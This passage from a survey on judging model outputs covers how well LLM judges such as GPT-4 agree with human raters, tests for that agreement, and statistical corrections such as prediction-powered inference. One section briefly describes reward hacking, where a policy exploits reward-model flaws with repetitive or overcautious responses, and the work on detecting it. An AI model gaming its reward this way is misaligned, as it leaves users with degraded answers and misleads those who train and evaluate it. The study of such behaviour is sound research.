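Whether a judge meets a fixed threshold for agreement with people, such as a kappa of 0.8, would depend largely on how clear the task was. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 model judges with people whose average kappa with one another was 0.801, and put 27 of the judges in its top tier. GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.792 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.768. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured 0.451 and 0.440 for the same two models.

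A formal test proposed by Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses the annotators themselves as the standard. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees better with the rest. Let $\rho_f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that annotator if the data show, with statistical significance, that

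$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of using a model. The researchers set it at 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed the test on nine of them with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, where no model with a plain prompt beat any of the three annotators. GPT-4o matched the majority label there 68% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time, so anyone comparing only those percentages would have accepted GPT-4o as a judge.

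The failure on MT-Bench may be due more to too little data than to a bad judge. The dataset had only 120 comparisons with about two labels each, so the "remaining annotators" were usually one person. On SummEval's news summaries, all six models failed with a plain prompt. In smaller samples with four worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini beat more than half of the annotators on average, perhaps because the examples showed how people used the rating scale.

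The test also requires the same annotators to label every item, which is rare in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one label with the judge's. It compares the two panels using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that works for more than two raters. The judge passes if the data show that it raises the human panel's disagreement by no more than 10%. If the human panel's alpha is 0.28, its disagreement is 0.72, so alpha for the panel with the judge may be as low as about 0.21.

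With step-by-step prompts, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. When Omar and colleagues counted a pass with any of up to five prompting methods, the total rose to 95, or 47%. The higher figure is optimistic because trying several prompts gives each judge more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, so even recent judges need checking on each new task. About 100 items were often enough for this check.

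On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between model responses, human labels had an alpha of 0.28. Replacing one label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's instead lowered it to 0.24. On a dataset about persuasion, human labels had a similar alpha of 0.31, but no judge passed and the best mixed panel reached only 0.18.

Passing the test means little when the human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement among the annotators (alpha) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by following the larger of two groups of annotators and ignoring the smaller one. If people and the judge share a bias, such as a preference for padded responses, no test based on human labels can reveal it.

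A judge can also pass these tests while favouring one model. In the example where the judge gave model A a win rate of 70% instead of 50%, replacing one of three people with the judge would lower alpha only from 0.36 to 0.35, and the 10% rule allows a fall to 0.30. With enough items, that judge would pass Calderon and colleagues' test too, because it agrees with people as often as another person does.

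Researchers who want a trustworthy win rate should therefore check the direction of the disagreements. In the same example, one human label for each of the 100 pairs would produce about 32 disagreements, with the judge favouring A in 26 and B in 6. A sign test on that split gives a $p$-value of about 0.0005, so 100 labels would be enough to detect a 20-point lean. At the same rate of disagreement, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point lean would require about 1,000 labels, and many published differences between preference-trained models are 5 points or less.

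## Summarisation and dialogue studies that report both GPT-4 and human verdicts

Few studies that report GPT-4 win rates for preference-trained models also collect human verdicts on the same comparisons. Those that do show whether GPT-4 and people pick the same winner, and by the same margin.

### DPO against PPO on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues used only TL;DR summaries in their human study, so GPT-4 alone judged their dialogue responses. They compared three sets of summaries, chosen to range from good to poor, with summaries from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. The three sets came from DPO at temperature 0.25, SFT at 0.25, and PPO at 1.

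The raters were volunteers, mostly Stanford students in science and engineering, and each judged 25 pairs. Two people judged each pair with DPO or high-temperature PPO, and one person judged each SFT pair. GPT-4 had to pick a winner, but the human raters could choose "I can't tell" if the summaries were nearly identical. They chose it about 1% of the time, and the researchers dropped those answers.

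| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (simple) and a person | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (concise) and a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement, two people | 65% | – | 87% |

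With the simple prompt, GPT-4 chooses the summary that better covers the post's most important points. The concise prompt adds that the summary should be precise and concise, without unimportant details. GPT-4 slightly preferred PPO to DPO with the simple prompt and DPO to PPO with the concise one. With about 150 pairs, both results are close enough to 50% to be due to chance, so GPT-4 found no clear winner, whereas people had a modest preference.

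The human raters in the survey answered the same question, word for word, as in the simple prompt, yet the concise prompt gave win rates closer to theirs. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results for this reason, so the same data can't also serve as an independent test of it.

Agreement rates would not have revealed which prompt was better. For DPO, the concise prompt cut the gap between GPT-4's win rate and the human one from 11 points to 4, but agreement fell from 70% to 67%. With almost no ties, a reader can work out how the disagreements split. Let $h$ be the share of judgments in which only the person chose the model named in the column, and $g$ the share in which only GPT-4 did. Then

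$$h + g = 100\% - \text{agreement}, \qquad h - g = \text{human win rate} - \text{GPT-4's win rate}.$$

| Model | Prompt | Only the person chose it | Only GPT-4 chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Simple | 20.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO | Concise | 18.5% | 14.5% |
| SFT | Simple | 19.5% | 3.5% |
| SFT | Concise | 16% | 5% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | Simple | 9% | 5% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | Concise | 10% | 5% |

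With the concise prompt, the disagreements for DPO became more balanced but no less frequent, while those for SFT stayed lopsided. A split of 16% to 5% on 122 judgments would happen only about once in a hundred times if GPT-4 and people were equally likely to favour the SFT model when they disagreed.

In all three columns, GPT-4 gave the opponent more wins than people did. Its preference for longer summaries may be part of the reason, since asking for concision narrowed the gap with the human verdicts for both DPO and SFT. Some of the gap remained, so either the instruction only partly worked or GPT-4 also favoured some other feature of the PPO summaries.

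Much of the high agreement on PPO at temperature 1 would be expected by chance. Two judges who picked winners at random, but at the same rates as GPT-4 and the raters, would agree on 75% of those pairs, compared with 51% of the DPO pairs. A validation study can therefore report high agreement just because it includes an obviously weak model.

### MetaRM against SFT, PPO and DPO

Two papers from a group at Fudan University, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), report human and GPT-4 verdicts on both summaries and dialogue. They describe the same method and report many of the same results.

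The method, MetaRM, addresses a problem that arises during PPO. As the language model changes, its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model gets worse at telling the new responses apart. MetaRM first adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for the current responses, then updates it on the original human comparisons. The researchers repeated this for several rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, running PPO again each time.

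The evaluations compared each round's model with the SFT model, and the best round's model with ordinary PPO. Dou and colleagues added a comparison with DPO. GPT-4 judged each pair once, in random order, and the human evaluators didn't know which model had written which response. The table shows selected rows, with MetaRM's wins, ties and losses as percentages.

| Task | Opponent | GPT-4 | People |
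|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SFT, round 1 | 44 / 44 / 12 | 48 / 32 / 20 |
| Harmlessness | SFT, round 3 | 69 / 28 / 3 | 72 / 22 / 6 |
| Harmlessness | PPO | 54 / 31 / 15 | 58 / 24 / 18 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 49 / 16 / 35 | 53 / 14 / 33 |
| Helpfulness | SFT, round 1 | 39 / 52 / 9 | 44 / 39 / 17 |
| Helpfulness | SFT, round 3 | 73 / 23 / 4 | 69 / 29 / 2 |
| Helpfulness | PPO | 65 / 30 / 5 | 67 / 28 / 5 |
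| Helpfulness | DPO | 58 / 35 / 7 | 56 / 34 / 10 |
| Summaries | SFT, round 1 | 51 / 11 / 38 | 54 / 16 / 30 |
| Summaries | SFT, round 4 | 78 / 5 / 17 | 77 / 7 / 16 |
| Summaries | PPO | 62 / 7 / 31 | 54 / 19 / 27 |
| Summaries | DPO | 59 / 6 / 35 | 66 / 14 / 20 |

GPT-4 and people favoured MetaRM in every row. Both also rated the third round best for both kinds of dialogue and the fourth best for summaries. This agreement is good evidence that GPT-4 can detect large improvements. The comparisons with PPO and DPO probably overstate MetaRM's advantage slightly, because the researchers chose the round that had already scored best.

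In comparisons of summaries from MetaRM and PPO, GPT-4 gave MetaRM a win rate 8 points higher than people did because it declared fewer ties. Excluding ties, MetaRM won 62 of 93 comparisons according to GPT-4 and 54 of 81 according to people, or 66.7% in both cases. The net win rates are also close, at 31 and 27 points.

Against DPO, the GPT-4 and human results still differ when ties are left out. MetaRM's tie-excluded win rate was 63% with GPT-4 and 77% with people, and its net win rate was 24 points with GPT-4 and 46 with people. GPT-4's verdicts suggest that DPO was harder for MetaRM to beat than PPO on summaries, while the human verdicts suggest the opposite. On both dialogue tasks, both sets of verdicts suggest that DPO was harder to beat. However, nobody compared PPO and DPO directly here, and comparisons through a third model are unreliable.

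### What two rows reveal about agreement

A pair of rows sets a limit on how often GPT-4 and people can have agreed on individual items, provided that they judged the same ones. They can't both have chosen "win" more often than the smaller of their two win rates, and the same goes for ties and losses. With the subscripts $G$ for GPT-4 and $H$ for people, and all rates in percent,

$$\text{agreement} \le \min(w_G, w_H) + \min(t_G, t_H) + \min(l_G, l_H).$$

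Because each row adds up to 100, the right-hand side equals

$$100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|w_G - w_H| + |t_G - t_H| + |l_G - l_H|\big).$$

For helpfulness in round 1, GPT-4's verdicts split 39/52/9 and the human verdicts split 44/39/17, in percent. The two must therefore have differed on at least 13% of comparisons, so agreement was at most 87%. By the same calculation, agreement was at most 88% for summaries against PPO and 85% for summaries against DPO.

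Similar totals don't guarantee high agreement on individual responses. In round 4 on summaries, GPT-4 gave 78/5/17 and people gave 77/7/16, which allows agreement of up to 98%. But agreement could also have been as low as 55%, because the totals force an overlap only on wins, where 78 and 77 together exceed 100 by 55. Wang and colleagues write that human assessments "align closely" with GPT-4's, but the table supports that claim only for totals.

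For individual responses, Wang and colleagues report 91% agreement between GPT-4 and people and 93% among people, but they don't give the number of annotators or say how they treated ties. Across the 16 different pairs of rows in their paper, the GPT-4 and human totals allow at most about 94% agreement on average. If the 91% covers all those verdicts, ties included, differences between the totals account for at least 6 of the 9 points of disagreement, leaving less than 3 points for disagreements that cancel out in the totals. In the DPO study, differences in win rates with the concise prompt accounted for only 4 of the 33 points of disagreement.

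The 91% figure is therefore possible but surprising. It may leave out ties or come from a different set of comparisons. The 93% agreement among people is also unusually high. Wang and colleagues cite rates of 63% and 73% from earlier preference data, and Rafailov and colleagues' raters agreed on 65% of the DPO pairs.

The two figures may not be comparable with each other either. If GPT-4's 91% is agreement with a pooled human label, it has an advantage over one person's agreement with another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* gives an example from commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes. On messages rated low for explaining why a change was made, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while agreement between people was 0.40. Comparing GPT-4 with individual raters instead reduced its lead from about 0.24 to 0.07. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this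 problem by comparing GPT-4 with one person at a time.

Wang and colleagues also checked GPT-4 against human labels in a different way, with much more varied results. They trained ten reward models on the Helpful and Harmless data and measured how strongly, on average, the models favoured the response the crowdworker had chosen. They then sorted the validation pairs by this average, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them.

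| Reward models' average preference for the crowdworker's choice | GPT-4's agreement with the crowdworker |
|---|---|
| Strongest 500 pairs | 95.6% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest 500 pairs | 16.4% |

In one pair with a preference near zero, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Probably no one could choose reliably between these.

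The 16.4% isn't a fair measure of GPT-4, because the researchers sorted the pairs by how much the reward models disagreed with the crowdworker. Many of those human labels are probably wrong, though the reward models and GPT-4 could also share a bias. Like the MT-Bench results, the spread shows that an agreement rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

### Uncertain prompts and small samples

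For dialogue, Wang and colleagues used 100 prompts to test helpfulness and 100 red-teaming prompts to test harmlessness. They don't state how many summaries they compared. Dou and colleagues mention 100 prompts from "the test datasets" without giving a number for each task. Every percentage in both papers is a whole number, which is consistent with 100 comparisons per row. If each row does have 100 comparisons, changing one verdict would move a result by one percentage point, and many of the differences between the GPT-4 and human results are only a few points.

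A bigger problem is that the summary prompt printed in both papers is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's tie rates. Its instructions are to "assess the potential harm" of two TL;DR summaries and to consider negative effects on the user and society. Accuracy and coverage aren't among the criteria, and length appears only in an instruction to ignore it. Most summaries of ordinary Reddit posts are equally harmless, so a judge that followed this prompt closely should have declared ties on most pairs. GPT-4 declared ties on only 5% to 15%. Either it answered the prompt's last question, "Which one is better?", on general quality, or the researchers used a different prompt from the one they printed.

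*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) uses a TL;DR prompt that has GPT-4o consider accuracy, completeness, relevance and conciseness, and allows a tie. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* uses relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency as criteria for summaries, and helpfulness for dialogue.

For dialogue, Wang and colleagues and Dou and colleagues print identical results but different prompts. The Part II prompt asks which response is more helpful and more harmless, while the MetaRM prompt asks only about harm, so it is unclear which question GPT-4 answered. The human evaluators were asked a third question, which response was of higher quality, more useful and harmless. Some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and people may therefore come from different instructions.

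Even a clear criterion may not determine the verdict. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which dialogue response was "more helpful". In one of their examples, a user wants J.B. Pritzker's home address. The crowdworker had chosen a response that gave some background on the Pritzker family but no address, while the DPO model refused to help. GPT-4 preferred the refusal because it emphasised privacy and the law, neither of which is in the prompt.

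### Ties on summaries and dialogue

In the Fudan group's MetaRM paper, GPT-4 rated more dialogue comparisons as ties than human judges did, and fewer summary comparisons. The averages below cover all the paper's comparisons with SFT, PPO and DPO.

| Task | Rows | GPT-4's average tie rate | People's average tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 6 | 30.2% | 24.5% |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 33.3% | 30.0% |
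| Summaries | 7 | 9.4% | 13.6% |

GPT-4 declared more ties than people in 11 of the 12 dialogue rows and fewer in six of the seven summary rows. The rows aren't independent, because they share models and probably prompts, but GPT-4 also declared more ties than people on harmful prompts in the same group's earlier experiments, run in 2023 with an English-language RLHF model. Those extra ties didn't change which model won, because the RLHF model was far ahead, with people preferring its responses 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time. On helpfulness, people preferred the RLHF model by a closer 44% to 30%, and GPT-4's verdicts showed a larger improvement than theirs did.

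Harmlessness produces many ties because two responses are often equally safe. For this reason, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked people to rate each response separately as harmless or harmful. People rated 76% of the RLHF model's responses harmless, and 64% of the SFT model's. If the ratings of the two models' responses were independent, a pair would get the same rating with probability

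$$0.76 \times 0.64 + 0.24 \times 0.36 \approx 57\%.$$

The true figure is probably higher, since some prompts are more likely than others to draw a harmful response from any model. A judge that considered only safety would therefore declare most pairs tied. The Fudan group's human evaluators also had to consider quality and usefulness, which gave them a reason to choose between two safe responses. That may explain why they declared fewer ties than GPT-4.

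Lee and colleagues had people rank summaries and helpful dialogue responses without allowing ties. The RLHF model beat the SFT model 73% of the time on summaries and 64% on helpful dialogue. The most comparable measure in the Fudan group's results is therefore the win rate with ties excluded, which was 72% for MetaRM on helpfulness in round 1.

### Later studies with human checks

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used three kinds of judge to compare training methods. They studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward model, such as by writing repetitive or overcautious responses. They found that a large change in the strength of the signal passing through the network's last layer accompanies reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, adds a penalty for this change to PPO. They compared it with two other versions of PPO,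 one that penalises drift from the SFT model and one that penalises length.

The results below are wins, ties and losses for EPPO with Llama 3 8B. The dialogue prompts come from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, and the summaries are of Reddit posts.

| Task | Opponent | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | PPO with drift penalty | 51 / 29 / 20 | 50 / 27 / 23 | 49 / 32 / 19 |
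| Dialogue | PPO with length penalty | 58 / 26 / 16 | 56 / 23 / 21 | 54 / 29 / 17 |
| Summaries | PPO with drift penalty | 57 / 25 / 18 | 55 / 21 / 24 | 51 / 29 / 20 |
| Summaries | PPO with length penalty | 46 / 32 / 22 | 49 / 25 / 26 | 45 / 30 / 25 |

All three judges preferred EPPO in all four rows and agreed on which opponent was harder to beat in each task. GPT-4 gave EPPO a larger net win rate than people did in each row, by 1 to 8 points. EPPO's net win rate averaged 29 points with Claude as judge, which is closer to the human average of 29.5 than GPT-4's average of 34. Based on the totals, GPT-4 and people could have agreed on at most 94% to 97% of individual pairs, but the totals don't show how often they did.

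Two experts in alignment research gave the human verdicts, reconsidering any pair they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. This probably removes careless errors, but the consensus verdicts don't show how often the two experts disagreed at first, so a reader can't compare GPT-4 with an ordinary human rater.

Unlike the MetaRM results, these show similar tie rates for summaries and dialogue. This may be because Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders, with prompts that ask it to rank the two responses and don't mention ties. Most of GPT-4's ties therefore probably come from verdicts that changed with the order, while the experts' ties are pairs they considered equal. GPT-4 and people can have nearly the same tie rate even if they find different pairs hard to separate.

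Miao and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a list of signs of reward hacking and had it label individual dialogue responses. Its labels matched the experts' on 97.5% of 200 cases. They found that simple instructions weren't enough for GPT-4 to identify hacking precisely in summaries, so they used a detector based on a reward model's internal representations instead. The detector's labels matched the experts' on 95% of 200 cases.

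*Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025) checked GPT-4o against human ratings on only 15 samples, using six criteria such as faithfulness and accessibility. The kappas ranged from 0.58 to 0.64, and GPT-4o then judged the full test sets of three datasets. Fifteen samples are enough to detect a judge that doesn't work at all, but too few to detect a bias of a few points towards one system. GPT-4o scored its own summaries below those of the fine-tuned models, so at least the likely bias towards its own output was absent.

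Other researchers report precision and recall instead of agreement. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) compares GPT-4o's verdicts with people's on creative writing by a model called SpyRL. On overall quality, people agreed with 91.0% of the wins that GPT-4o gave SpyRL (precision), and GPT-4o agreed with 93.8% of the wins that people gave it (recall). Dividing recall by precision shows that GPT-4o gave SpyRL only about 3% more wins than people did. But neither measure shows how well GPT-4o identified losses and ties, and high scores are easier to get on both when one model usually wins. A judge that always chose SpyRL would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to SpyRL's human win rate.

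Many papers rely on earlier validation instead of collecting new human labels. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) cites previous studies as evidence that GPT-4's judgments match human preferences, then uses GPT-4 to compare several reward models on the Helpful and Harmless data. Some of its results are lopsided enough that a moderate bias wouldn't change the winner, but others are close. In one test, adding a new penalty to the paper's own reward model gave 26.3% wins, 49.7% ties and 24.0% losses on helpfulness, a net lead of 2.3 points. By comparison, one added request for concision in the DPO study moved GPT-4's win rate by 7 points, or 14 points in the net win rate.

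## Combining human labels and model verdicts in one estimate

A win rate from a hundred human labels has a standard error of about 5 points. A thousand judge verdicts reduce that to about 1.5 points, but the resulting win rate may be biased. Researchers who have both can use the human labels in three ways.

Evaluators can check the judge against human labels and report its win rate unchanged, have people decide the pairs where the judge's verdict is uncertain, or use a random sample of labels to estimate the error in the judge's win rate and subtract it. Checking alone leaves the judge's bias in the reported results. For example, even with the concise prompt, GPT-4's win rate for Rafailov and colleagues' SFT model was 11 points below the human one.

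### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Wang and colleagues, who compared Vicuna with ChatGPT on 80 questions, measured doubt by having GPT-4 judge each question repeatedly. It gave three pairs of scores in each order, which makes six verdicts per question. If $p_v$ is the share of the six that are wins, ties or losses, the doubt score is their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v \in \{\text{win, tie, loss}\}} p_v \log p_v.$$

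Six identical verdicts get a score of 0, a five-to-one split gets 0.45, three wins and three losses get 0.69, and two each of win, tie and loss get 1.10. Position bias, random variation or a close pair can cause a high score. The score doesn't show which one did, but each is a reason to ask a person.

Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's verdict with the majority label of three people on the 16 questions (20%) with the highest scores. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, slightly above the 71.7% average for a single annotator. They estimated the cost at $23.10, compared with $30 for one person to label everything.

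Both figures overstate the method's benefit. The answer key was the majority label of the same three people, so the 16 questions were bound to be scored as correct. Accuracy rose by nine questions, so GPT-4 had been wrong on nine of the 16. Sixteen questions chosen at random would have contained six of its errors on average, and correcting those would have raised accuracy to 70%. The entropy score therefore accounts for about three of the nine corrected questions, and a random choice would do at least as well 8% of the time. With ChatGPT as the judge, the score picked out ten errors, compared with the six to seven expected by chance, so it probably does help.

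The full cost is $24.4, with $18 for three people's labels and $6.38 for GPT-4. The $23.1 figure includes only four fifths of GPT-4's cost, but GPT-4 has to judge all 80 questions before anyone can rank them by uncertainty.

The larger weakness is that entropy can't reveal an error the judge makes every time. If GPT-4 prefers the longer response in all six verdicts, the entropy is zero and the pair isn't sent to a person. On the 64 questions left to GPT-4, it matched the majority on only 43. The resulting table uses human labels for the fifth with the highest entropy and GPT-4's verdicts for the rest, so its win rate can still be biased.

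### Correcting the judge's win rate

A random sample of labels can correct the errors that the judge makes consistently. Let $h$ be the human verdict on a pair and $f$ the judge's, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The researcher wants the average of $h$ over all pairs of this kind, and

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[h - f].$$

Judge verdicts are cheap, so a large set of $N$ pairs gives a precise estimate of the first term on the right. The second term is the judge's average error with its sign reversed, and a small set of $n$ pairs with both kinds of label gives an estimate of it. Adding the two gives

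$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - f_j).$$

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI). On average, its estimate equals the human win rate no matter how bad the judge is, as long as the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the same population as the other pairs.

Suppose a judge gives a model a win rate of 62% on 1,000 pairs. On 100 separate pairs, the model's win rate is 54% by human labels and 60% by the judge's verdicts. The judge's rate is 6 points too high on the labelled pairs, so the estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

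The two sets are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-f)}{n}.$$

Without ties, $(h-f)^2$ is 1 when the person and the judge disagree and 0 when they agree. The variance of $h-f$ is therefore the disagreement rate minus the squared bias. If they disagree on 15% of pairs in the long run, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000} + \frac{0.15 - 0.06^2}{100}} \approx 0.041.$$

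The combined estimate has a standard error of 4.1 points, against 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. The researcher would have needed 146 human labels to get the same precision without the judge. The 95% interval still runs from 48% to 64%, so even the combined data don't show that the model is better than its opponent.

Nearly all the remaining error comes from the 100 labelled pairs. Another 9,000 judge verdicts would lower the standard error only from 4.1 to 3.9 points.

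The same formula works with ties if each tie is scored as one half. It then estimates the human half-credit score, with sample variances replacing the variances above. A researcher who wants the full table can correct the win, tie and loss rates separately, and they will still add up to 100%.

### Which pairs to label, and in what order

It is tempting to spend the human labels on the pairs with the highest entropy and then put them into this estimator. That breaks it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 pairs are doubtful and the judge is 22 points too generous on them, but only 2 points too generous on the other 800. The overall bias is

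$$0.2 \times 22 + 0.8 \times 2 = 6 \text{ points}.$$

If all 100 labels come from doubtful pairs, the researcher subtracts 22 points instead of 6 and reports a win rate of 40% instead of 56%.

A researcher can still label doubtful pairs more often, provided that every pair has a known chance $\pi_i$ of getting a label. When the labelled pairs come from the judged set itself, the correction becomes

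$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \text{ labelled}} \frac{h_i - f_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each human-labeled pair is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being labeled, so a pair with a one-in-four chance counts as four pairs. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of easy pairs if they had no chance of being labeled.

Favouring doubtful pairs for human labelling reduces the standard error only slightly. If people and the judge disagree on 45% of the doubtful pairs and 7.5% of the others, the best division of 100 labels is about 37 doubtful pairs and 63 others, which lowers the standard error from 4.1 to about 3.8 points. Most labels should still go to the pairs that look easy, because there are four times as many of them and the judge's bias on them therefore has four times the weight in the estimate.

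The correction removes the judge's average position bias only if the large set and the labelled set have the same mix of response orders. Suppose the judge gives the model 72% when its responses come first and 52% when they come second, so random order gives 62%. If the large set always showed the model's responses first and the labelled set used random order, subtracting the 6-point correction would give 72 − 6 = 66%, which is 10 points too high.

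Researchers should therefore randomise the judge's order in both sets, or run the judge in both orders everywhere and average the two verdicts. Averaging requires only extra judge calls and usually makes $f$ less noisy. The order should be random for human labellers too, since any preference they have for one position would otherwise become part of the target. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate so that each order gets half the weight.

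Researchers should also choose the judge's prompt using different labelled pairs from the ones they use to estimate its bias. If they try several prompts and keep the one whose verdicts are closest to the human labels, they will underestimate that prompt's bias when they measure it on the same labels.

### Deciding how much to trust the judge

Plain PPI can have a larger standard error than the human labels alone. The variance of the human verdicts is at most 0.25, so when people and the judge disagree on much more than a quarter of the pairs, the correction adds more noise than using the judge removes. GPT-4 disagreed with people on 33% of Rafailov and colleagues' DPO pairs. With 100 human labels, plain PPI on those pairs would have a standard error of at least 5.7 points, compared with 4.9 for the labels alone.

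A weight $\lambda$ fixes this:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

Here $\bar h_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the human and judge averages on the labelled pairs, and $\bar f_N$ is the judge's average on the large set. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives plain PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The weight with the smallest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}.$$

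In the example, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.65. The judge gave the model 60% on the labelled pairs and 62% on the others, which suggests that the labelled pairs were slightly unfavourable to it. The tuned estimate adds 0.65 of that 2-point gap to the 54% from human labels, giving 55.3%. Its standard error is 3.7 points, about what 180 human labels alone would give.

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, derive essentially the same estimator from control variates, an old technique for reducing random error in simulations. They show that, with enough judge verdicts, the estimator reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between human and judge verdicts. A researcher can estimate $\rho^2$ from a small pilot to decide whether the judge is worth using.

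Zhou and colleagues measured the average saving on human votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, using pairs of models with at least 100 votes and counting ties as one half.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B, a reward model | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork-8B, a reward model | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B after fine-tuning | 24.8% | 12.6% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, a researcher would need about 878 human labels instead of 1,000. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reduced the number of labels needed by as much on Chatbot Arena, perhaps partly because it gives a probability for each response instead of only a verdict. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the votes, the error fell by the amount predicted from $\rho^2$.

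The best result came from fine-tuning Skywork-8B on existing human votes, leaving out every comparison that involved the model under test. Reusing old votes reduces the need for new labels. This suits a laboratory that will evaluate many models on the same kind of prompt, but a researcher starting on a new task has no old votes to reuse.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978, uses the test's two error rates. For a judge, let $q_1$ be the share of human wins that it also calls wins, and $q_0$ the share of human losses that it also calls losses. Its win rate $p$ is then

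$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, $q_1$ is 0.917 and $q_0$ is 0.772, which gives $\theta = 0.392/0.689$, or 56.9%. The variance formula from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives this estimate a larger standard error than that of the human labels alone.

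| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62.0% | 1.5 points, ignoring bias |
| People alone | 54.0% | 5.0 points |
| Plain PPI | 56.0% | 4.1 points |
| Tuned PPI | 55.3% | 3.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 56.9% | 5.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses only the error rates from the labelled pairs and ignores the human win rate on them, which is the most direct evidence. It also divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is close to zero for a weak judge. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, plain PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect. A full maximum-likelihood fit, which uses both the error rates and the human win rate, is as precise as tuned PPI. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses the error rates in a constrained maximum-likelihood fit, and has a version that lets judge performance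 vary across kinds of output.

An advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the labelled pairs need only have the same error rates as the rest, not the same win rate. In principle, a researcher could therefore measure a judge's error rates on one comparison and reuse them on another, but the rates may differ between comparisons. With Claude Opus 4 as the first model, Chen and colleagues estimated GPT-4o-mini's $q_0$ at 0.74 against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 against Qwen3-235B. The gap is large, though part of it is noise because each estimate rests on about 50 labels.

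They then tested all the methods on three Chatbot Arena comparisons with between 414 and 494 human votes, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 trials, they treated a random 10% of the votes as known and tried to estimate the win rate across all the votes. The 90% intervals from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts alone never contained that win rate on two of the three comparisons, and GPT-5.2's never did on one. Tuned PPI's intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide. Plain PPI's were 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were nearly useless at 76 to 96 points.

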